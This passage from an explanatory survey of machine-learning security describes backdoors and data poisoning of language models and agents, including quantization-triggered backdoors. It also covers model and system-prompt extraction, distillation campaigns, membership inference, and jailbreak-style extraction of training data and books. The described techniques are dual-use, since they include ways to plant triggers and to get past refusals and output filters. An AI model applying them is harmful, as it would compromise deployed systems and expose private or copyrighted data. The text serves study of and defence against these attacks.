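| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they performed as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks.

These results come from documents that state the rule as a fact, such as a technical note that a certain path requires the command. Sample conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% with the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning overwrites a pattern of responses more easily than a belief about how a system works.

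The attack used about half a million poisoned documents. With only 2,500, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, although this figure comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test the much stronger file-path trigger at lower doses, so the 250-document result cannot yet be extended to agents that run harmful commands.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They poisoned 0.1% of the data to make models favour one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, without using a trigger. Before fine-tuning, the poison raised the preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 in the largest (1.3 billion). Clean chat data may affect a general preference more than a behaviour that depends on a trigger.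 Graf and colleagues also made their poison by repeating 40 examples, while Hu and colleagues used documents on thousands of topics.

### Poisoned fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets, but contractors or users often supply the examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. For b poisoned examples in a dataset of N, the share of triggered requests that the model obeyed was close to

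0.86 · N^(−0.86^b).

By this formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. Other formulas would also fit the data, but the amount of clean data clearly made little difference. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 examples, even though its poisoned answers consisted only of the word "Sure". After writing that word, some models gave harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped.

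An attacker who works as a rater can also poison preference data by adding a trigger to harmful requests and marking the harmful answer as better. The model that predicts human preferences then learns to give compliance a high score whenever the trigger is present, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to comply with requests that contain it. Rando and Tramèr demonstrated such an attack in 2023.

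Some fine-tuning attacks do depend on the percentage of training examples that are poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to answer unrelated questions briefly. They deleted every answer that hinted at the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models still named the subject as their favourite far more often than models trained on clean answers. In the tests with Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which is 40% in both cases.

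Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes one that makes a model answer in German when the user is called Michael. Training on poisoned examples alone had no effect, but training on a mixture with 30% poisoned examples produced German answers to 58.7% of prompts with the name. The clean examples, which had other names or none, probably made the German answers depend on the name. A developer who tests suspicious examples by training on them separately could therefore miss the backdoor.

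### Model files that hide a backdoor

Someone who uploads a model to a sharing site controls all of it and does not need to get past a developer's filters. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list tampered weights, tokenizers, loading code and adapters (small add-on files that modify a model). Opening a file in some formats can run a hidden program. Safer formats store only numbers, but the numbers can still encode a backdoor.

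In 2023 Mithril Security edited an open-weight model so that it output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under a name one letter different from the real developer's. The edit barely affected the model's performance on a standard test.

A model can also pass every test and become harmful only when the user compresses it. Many people round a model's weights so that it fits on a smaller computer. Suppose the program rounds to the nearest tenth, so that every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) how an attacker can use this:

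1. Fine-tune the model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, work out the range of values that round to the same number.
3. Train the model to behave well again, using projected gradient descent to keep every weight within its range.

The attacker uploads the well-behaved version, and rounding turns it back into the harmful one. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning acts as the trigger instead. Users therefore need to test the exact version they will deploy, after any compression or fine-tuning. A digital signature on the original file proves who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show whether the publisher trained it on poisoned data.

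### Artists who poison their own pictures

Some artists use poisoning to deter companies from training on their work without permission. Nightshade, a tool from Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, adapts the feature-collision attack to image generators. To attack the word "dog", it alters correctly captioned pictures of dogs so that their features nearly match those of cat pictures. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures draws cats when a user asks for dogs.

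In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt the output of Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, for a single prompt. So few can work because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of most subjects. The damage also spread to prompts containing related words.

Nightshade's protection depends on developers failing to notice the changes it makes to images. LightShed, a tool presented by another group of researchers in 2025, detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of the change. Artists cannot update pictures that a company has already copied, so the company can wait for a better detector.

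### Keeping poison out of the data

The maker of an image list can publish a hash of each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This stops the expired-domain attack, provided that the original pictures were clean and the downloader checks the hashes. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now include hashes. But website owners also resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. Of 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Strict checking would therefore discard most of the usable pictures.

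Carlini and colleagues recommend that Wikipedia delay each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of corrections that arrive in time from 50% to 90%.

Ordinary web pages have no trusted original to compare against. Graf and colleagues propose recording where each piece of text came from, separating comments from the main text and giving less weight to sites where anyone can post. This could stop attacks made through comments, but it would not stop an attacker who owns the site. In their tests, having a language model rewrite the training data removed gibberish triggers, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

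Poisoned data is even harder to filter when no individual example looks wrong. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on their fine-tuning data. One used a language model, given an exact description of how the attack worked, to screen the examples, and another used a model to paraphrase every answer. None reliably stopped the attack. Most of these tests used data that was entirely poisoned, so many poisoned examples remained even after some were removed.

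### Finding a backdoor in a language model

Neural Cleanse checks a classifier's classes one by one, but a language model has too many possible outputs for this. The Trigger in the Haystack scanner (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) instead looks for triggers in text the model generates, since the model may have memorised poisoned examples.

This approach works best when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. Another scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's planted output instead of the trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it missed backdoors triggered by any sufficiently long input.

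Other methods examine the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test of how fine-tuning changed them. The test initially flagged two of six clean models, because their developers had used a smaller training step. Once corrected for the size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. The models were small, and the threshold for one of the three model families was based on a single clean example.

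*TokenScanner* (2026) reports finding 96.55% of backdoored adapters for image generators while wrongly flagging 10.95% of clean ones. If 10 of the 10,000 adapters on a sharing site contained backdoors, the scanner would probably find nearly all 10, but it would also flag about 1,100 clean adapters. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged adapters would contain a backdoor.

A defender who already knows the trigger can detect prompts containing it very accurately by looking inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, some of these features only detected the trigger, and switching them off did not always stop the planted behaviour. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider checking each command before it runs more practical, because the attack must eventually produce the harmful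 command whatever the trigger is.

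## What can be copied from a model by querying it?

An attacker who can only query a model can still copy much of it. They can work out the parameters of simple models and some small neural networks from the answers. Researchers have recovered the last layer from commercial language models. An attacker can also copy some of a model's behaviour, without recovering its parameters, by training another model on its answers.

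People may copy a model to avoid paying for queries, to build a competing product or to prepare another attack, such as the evasion attacks described earlier, which use substitute models.

### Solving for the parameters

Suppose a fraud classifier uses only two features and computes the probability of fraud as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))).

The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), then equal w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. This expression has three unknown numbers, so three queries are enough to find them.

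| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.622 | 0.5 | w₂ = 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 |

If a prediction service returns confidence scores, an attacker can copy a binary logistic regression model with d features by sending d + 1 queries and solving the resulting equations for the model's parameters. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested equation solving on two models they had set up in their own accounts with Amazon's prediction service. The attacks took 650 and 1,485 queries, and each took less than three minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

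Copying a decision tree requires a different method. A tree sends each input through a series of questions to an endpoint, and all inputs that reach the same endpoint get the same confidence value. That value often identifies the endpoint, so the attacker can change one feature at a time and note when the value changes. Tramèr and colleagues copied two trees on BigML, another prediction service, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

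### Finding where the output bends

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, the kind described earlier that turns negative numbers into zero. The network's output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, and there it bends. Take a network with a single unit:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1).

If the attacker holds x₂ at 0 and raises x₁, the output stays at 0 until x₁ = 0.5 and then rises at a rate of 6. An interval contains a bend if the rates at its two ends differ, and the attacker can locate the bend by repeatedly halving the interval. By taking small steps around the bend, the attacker finds that the slope jumps by 6 in the x₁ direction and by 3 in the x₂ direction, so the two weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The unit's input must be 0 at the bend, so taking the weights as 2 and 1 gives 2 × 0.5 + b = 0 and b = −1. The attacker can't tell this network from max(0,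 6x₁ + 3x₂ − 3), which gives the same output for every input.

With many units, subtracting the slopes on the two sides of a bend cancels the contribution of every unit that did not switch. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) recovers a network's first layer this way, then solves for its last layer by least squares. After the subtraction, the attacker still doesn't know on which side of the bend the unit is off. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), the attacker finds out by using a step that changes only that unit's input and checking on which side the output stays the same. The attacker can then undo the first layer's arithmetic and move on to the next layer.

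If a service returns only labels, an attacker can't see these slopes but can search for corners in the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at an angle where a unit switches on or off. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that these assumptions become unrealistic in deeper networks, where the number of queries needed to meet them can grow exponentially with depth. It proposes recovering the missing weights from bends in later layers.

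*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) copies networks with four and six hidden layers, each 16 units wide, using only the labels they output. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs. This figure does not directly measure agreement on the images of digits and clothes that the networks were trained on.

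One defence, TraintoDefend, trains the units in a layer to resemble each other, so that an attacker has trouble telling which measurements belong to the same unit. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) breaks this defence by collecting more bends whenever a unit's weights are incomplete and regrouping the measurements.

### Why a hardness proof does not protect real networks

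*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* also proves that copying a network's exact behaviour is intractable in the worst case. For example, a network might output 0 for every combination of inputs except one. If it has ten inputs with 100 possible values each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and an attacker sees only 0s until a query hits the right one.

Such a network would be useless for most purposes. Training tends to produce units that switch on for some ordinary inputs and off for others, so an attacker soon finds the bends. The proof shows that no method can copy every possible network efficiently, but a method could still copy most trained ones. Even so, the 2026 label-only attack misses "dead" and "almost-dead" units, which never or hardly ever switch. The signature backdoor described earlier also hardly ever switches on, so a copy made through queries would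 almost certainly lack it.

### The last layer of a language model

These methods do not work on large language models. An attacker can't make very small changes to the input, because it consists of whole tokens, and the models are far larger and contain components other than ReLU units. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, instead started from the output and recovered the last layer.

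A language model first turns the text p into a list of h numbers, g(p), where h is the model's width. The last layer, a matrix W, turns these into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p).

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while the model's width h is only a few thousand, so the scores cannot vary freely. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a width of 2, and two prompts give the scores (1, 2, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 1, 1). Every other prompt must then give some combination of these lists, such as (2, 5, 1, 7), which is twice the first plus the second. An attacker who finds that a third list is a combination of the first two can infer that the width is 2.

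For a real model, the attacker collects more than h lists of scores and uses singular value decomposition to count how many are independent. The same calculation yields W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix, so the attacker knows the layer except for a change of coordinates.

Commercial services did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it also let users add a bias B to the score of any token they chose. With a large enough bias, any token i enters the top five alongside the usual favourite, R. If y stands for the log-probabilities returned, then

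z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B,

because the softmax subtracts the same amount from both. Each query revealed four scores in this way.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
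| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the tests in advance and confirmed the widths, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities would not have stopped it, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until that token becomes the output, and the gap between the scores can be worked out from the bias required. The most efficient version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the original attack.

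Carlini and colleagues knew of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layers behind it. A competitor may benefit most from learning the layer's width, which gives a rough idea of the size of the whole model.

### Copying behaviour by distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns to predict each token of the teacher's answers, with the same loss as in ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs only the teacher's text, and the two models can differ in size and design. The student may perform well on the tasks in its training data without matching the teacher elsewhere, whereas a copy of the teacher's parameters would behave like the original on every input.

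AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. A useful dataset can be small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

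### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the accounts came through resellers.

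*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported a larger accusation in June. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, the figure for Alibaba was more than 151 million exchanges for May to July, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026). The periods overlap, so the two figures cannot be added.

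Anthropic cited internet addresses, shared payment methods and account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but did not publish the underlying records with the February accusation. It also competes with these companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China.

The US government made a similar accusation on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI.

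The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. This inconsistency is a reason not to rely on the advisory's model-by-model lists, though it does not refute the general accusation.

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded but did not address any of the specific allegations, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard, Chen and Li report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims,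 vows countermeasures* (2026). In talks with US officials in July, Chinese regulators had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

### How much does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

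The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model gained from distillation. A few billion tokens is tiny beside the trillions used in pretraining but a lot for fine-tuning, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model behaves. Distillation could therefore account for much of a model's skill at coding or using tools but very little of its general knowledge. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the American models' outputs, which only the developers can do.

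Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If American companies block most distillation and Chinese models still keep pace, that would be evidence that distillation was only one factor in their progress.

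### Stealing the system prompt

An attacker may want a company's instructions to its model more than the model itself. The system prompt of the bank's agent might set out when it can grant a refund, which would help anyone trying to persuade it to grant one. The prompt is in the model's context along with the user's messages, so a user can ask the model to repeat it.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), found that requests for a model's prompt often worked on the 11 language models they tested. A model may invent a plausible prompt, so the researchers asked in several ways and checked whether the answers agreed. They also tried blocking any reply that shared five consecutive words with the prompt, but attackers could get around this by having the model disguise the text, for example with a simple cipher.

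The prompt can leak even if the model never repeats it, because the prompt affects the probability of every token that follows. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from these probabilities and recovered 27% of prompts exactly from a version of Llama 2. OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. The bank should enforce its refund limit in the software that issues refunds.

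### Making copying harder

A limit on queries per account does little against an attacker with thousands of accounts. The campaign attributed to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, no more than an ordinary customer might have. Anthropic therefore looks for similar prompts and coordinated timing across many accounts. Resellers make detection harder by mixing distillation with unrelated requests, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

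Coarser outputs make a model's parameters harder to copy but often do not prevent copying. If the service in the two-feature example rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the attacker would still get weights of about 1.99 and 1.48 instead of 2 and 1.5. When Tramèr and colleagues used only labels, they needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still matched the originals on over 99% of possible inputs. Coarser probabilities hardly affect distillation, because the attacker needs only the text that ordinary customers receive.

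Hiding a model's reasoning removes some of the most useful training material. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, gives Anthropic's results for student models trained on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. The second score could reflect what the student learned from the summaries or how well it could already code. Distillers have also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

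Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that newer measures have reduced the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Classifiers now block attempts to extract reasoning, and new accounts on Anthropic's developer platform can no longer edit Claude's earlier context. Anthropic puts the rate of wrongly blocked requests below 0.1%. The company measured the reduction itself, and it would have trouble counting data taken by distillers it had not recognised. Distillers can also switch to another company's model.

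The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful as training data. Savani and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), which chooses tokens that keep the teacher's answers useful but make its reasoning harmful to a student model trained on it. In their tests, this substantially lowered the students' accuracy and somewhat lowered the teacher's. But the agencies report that Chinese companies try to detect such countermeasures by checking the quality of what they collect. The Next Web also objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

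Watermarks can help prove afterwards that one model was distilled from another. A watermarked model slightly favours certain tokens chosen using a secret key, and a student model trained on its text picks up the same preference. Sander and colleagues, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), detected this with high confidence in an open-weight student even when only 5% of its training text carried the watermark. However, Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that a distiller could remove the inherited watermark by paraphrasing the training data or by correcting the student's token probabilities, and that the second method preserved what the student had learned.

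A fingerprint identifies a model by a feature it already has. The last layer can serve as a fingerprint because the combinations of scores it can produce differ from model to model. Finlayson and colleagues, who discovered the last-layer attack independently in 2024, showed that a single full list of scores can reveal which model produced it. This would expose a company secretly running stolen weights, but not one that had distilled the model, since a student model normally has its own last layer.

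## What can an attacker learn about the training data?

A model's answers can reveal whether a particular record was in its training data, and a generative model may output passages of that data word for word. Training lowers the model's loss on the records it uses, so the model often responds differently to them than to other records. These attacks target training data, whereas a prompt injection can make an agent leak the emails it is reading.

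### Membership inference as a guessing game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game:

1. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records.
2. The challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data or a new one from the same source.
3. The attacker receives the record with its true label. They may query the model and collect other records from the source.
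4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member".

The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model's loss on it is below a threshold. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, it was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack is most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. Some images are so easy that any good classifier has a low loss on them, whether or not it trained on them.

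Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models in 2017 to learn how a model's outputs differ between members, the records it was trained on, and non-members. The attacker uses their own data to train several models similar to the target, so they know which records each model was trained on. They then train another network to tell members from non-members by the shadow models' outputs.

The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, uses shadow models to judge each record separately. Half of them train on the record and half do not. For each one, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives the true label and computes

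φ = ln( p / (1 − p) ),

which roughly follows a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the rest. They then query the target model once and compute

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out),

where N is the height of the bell curve at φ. A large Λ points to membership.

Suppose the target gives the true label a probability of 0.993, so φ = 5, and both curves have a variance of 1. For an unusual record, the means might be 5 for models trained with the record and 2 for models trained without it. Then Λ = exp(0) / exp(−4.5) = 90, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy record with means of 6 and 5.8, the same φ gives Λ = 0.84, which is slight evidence against membership. A loss threshold would treat the two records alike because the target's loss is the same on both.

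### Why false alarms matter

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that infer whether a user's data was in the training set. One is always right about 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

They therefore measure the share of members that an attack identifies (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000 (a false-positive rate of 0.1%). The table compares four attacks by this measure. The third gives high-confidence predictions only for unusual records.

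| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models and a trained detector | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

Even LiRA can raise many false alarms when members are rare. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data, LiRA would flag about 8 members and 10 non-members at the CIFAR-10 rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also finds that the attack's success depends strongly on how much higher a model's loss is on test data than on training data. Tests on overfit models therefore exaggerate the risk for models that overfit less.

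LiRA takes a lot of compute because the attacker must train many shadow models, 256 in the CIFAR tests. Each of those took only six minutes to train, but an attacker cannot train hundreds of copies of a large language model. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes RMIA, an attack that compares the target record with many others and needs far fewer shadow models. The attacker must still train at least one model under conditions like the target model's.

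### Membership inference on language models

Several studies reported good results on large language models without shadow models, with an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5.

Much of this success came from the test data. The researchers had used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. Topics and vocabulary change over time, so an attack could separate the two groups by their apparent dates. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple methods could outperform the published attacks without ever querying the model. When members and non-members came from the same source and period, the attacks often barely beat guessing.

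In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stronger attack would do better. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. Members and non-members were random halves of the same web data. Under normal training, with a single pass through the data, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest.

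An attack with a low AUC can still be accurate on the texts it scores highest, but LiRA was unreliable there too. Of the 1,000 texts that it scored highest for one model, 713 were in the training data. The attack worked better when the model had seen its training texts more than once. Its AUC was 0.744 against a small model that passed twice through half the data, compared with 0.620 against one that passed once through all of it.

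Membership is also hard to define for text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may largely overlap with one inside it, and that a paraphrase may carry the same sensitive information without matching any training text. An attacker who wants to know whether a model learned someone's address may not care which document contained it.

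### Inversion, property inference and gradients

Model inversion reconstructs what a class typically looks like. The attacker starts from a blank or random input and follows the gradient to raise the model's score for that class. Fredrikson and colleagues used this in 2015 to produce recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, given only a person's name and access to the model. The result is closer to an average of the class than to any one training photograph, but if each class is one person, that is enough to reveal the person's face. The plain method yields noise against many deep networks, as in the experiment by Salvatore and colleagues described earlier, so later attacks use a generative model to restrict the search to realistic images.

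In property inference, the attacker tries to learn facts about the whole dataset. They train shadow models on datasets with and without some property, then train a classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a target classifier trained on logs from bitcoin machines. Attacking it can reveal whether the machines had been patched against two well-known processor flaws, which would help someone planning to break into them.

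In federated learning, the server can sometimes work backwards from a participant's update to the private data. Take a fraud classifier with one weight per feature and a bias b. For a single payment x with label y (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate), the gradients are

∂L/∂w = (p − y) · x and ∂L/∂b = p − y.

Dividing the values sent for the weights by the value sent for the bias gives x exactly. If the participant sends (−8, −0.6) for the weights and −0.2 for the bias, the payment's features were 40 and 3.

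*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) proposed a search method for attacking deeper networks. The attacker invents an input and label, computes their gradient, and adjusts the input and label until the gradient matches the one the participant sent. This works best on updates from one or a few records, and averaging over many records makes it harder. However, *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest server can send participants a modified model that keeps individual records separate in the update. Encrypting the individual updates helps, but it also hides poisoned ones.

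### Extracting text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

An attacker can extract training data from a language model without already having a record to test. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, used membership inference to pick out passages that might be from the training data, and searched for them online. They found about 600 passages from the training data, some of which appeared in only one training document.

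Manual checks had missed most of the training data that language models reproduce. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) generated a billion tokens from each of several open models and automatically searched the training data for matches. They counted a passage as copied only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. Between 0.1% and 1.5% of the models' output met this standard. Matches this long are unlikely to be coincidental, since news articles written after the data was collected never shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with it, apart from direct quotations.

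ChatGPT at first seemed much safer, with a rate of 0.02%. Nasr and colleagues then found that asking it to repeat one word forever could make it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text resembling its pretraining data. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained real details such as phone numbers and email addresses. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. The attack worked only on that model, but it showed that training a model to behave as an assistant had not removed what it had memorised.

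### Extracting books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of particular books a model had memorised in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave the model 50 tokens of a book and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, repeating this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. Such probabilities are normally tiny. Even a model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% has only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of producing all 50.

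Researchers tested 200 books on 14 models. Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. Passages that the model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing covered 43% of the Harry Potter book, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. The researchers regenerated nearly the whole Harry Potter book from its opening words alone. They found no memorised passages in books published after the model's training, apart from copyright notices and famous quotations.

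Commercial models have refusal training and output filters, and they do not return the probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue and kept asking for more. Two models refused until the researchers tried many randomly altered versions of the instruction, a simple kind of jailbreak. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words as extracted. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the cost of the repeated requests for more text.

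| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of their safety. The book was also an extreme case, since most attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but in further tests it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. Attempts on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, recovered nothing.

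### The dispute over fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also bring back memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels made the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, sometimes more than 460 words at a stretch. Training on synthetic stories had little effect, which suggests that training on real books reactivates text memorised during pretraining.

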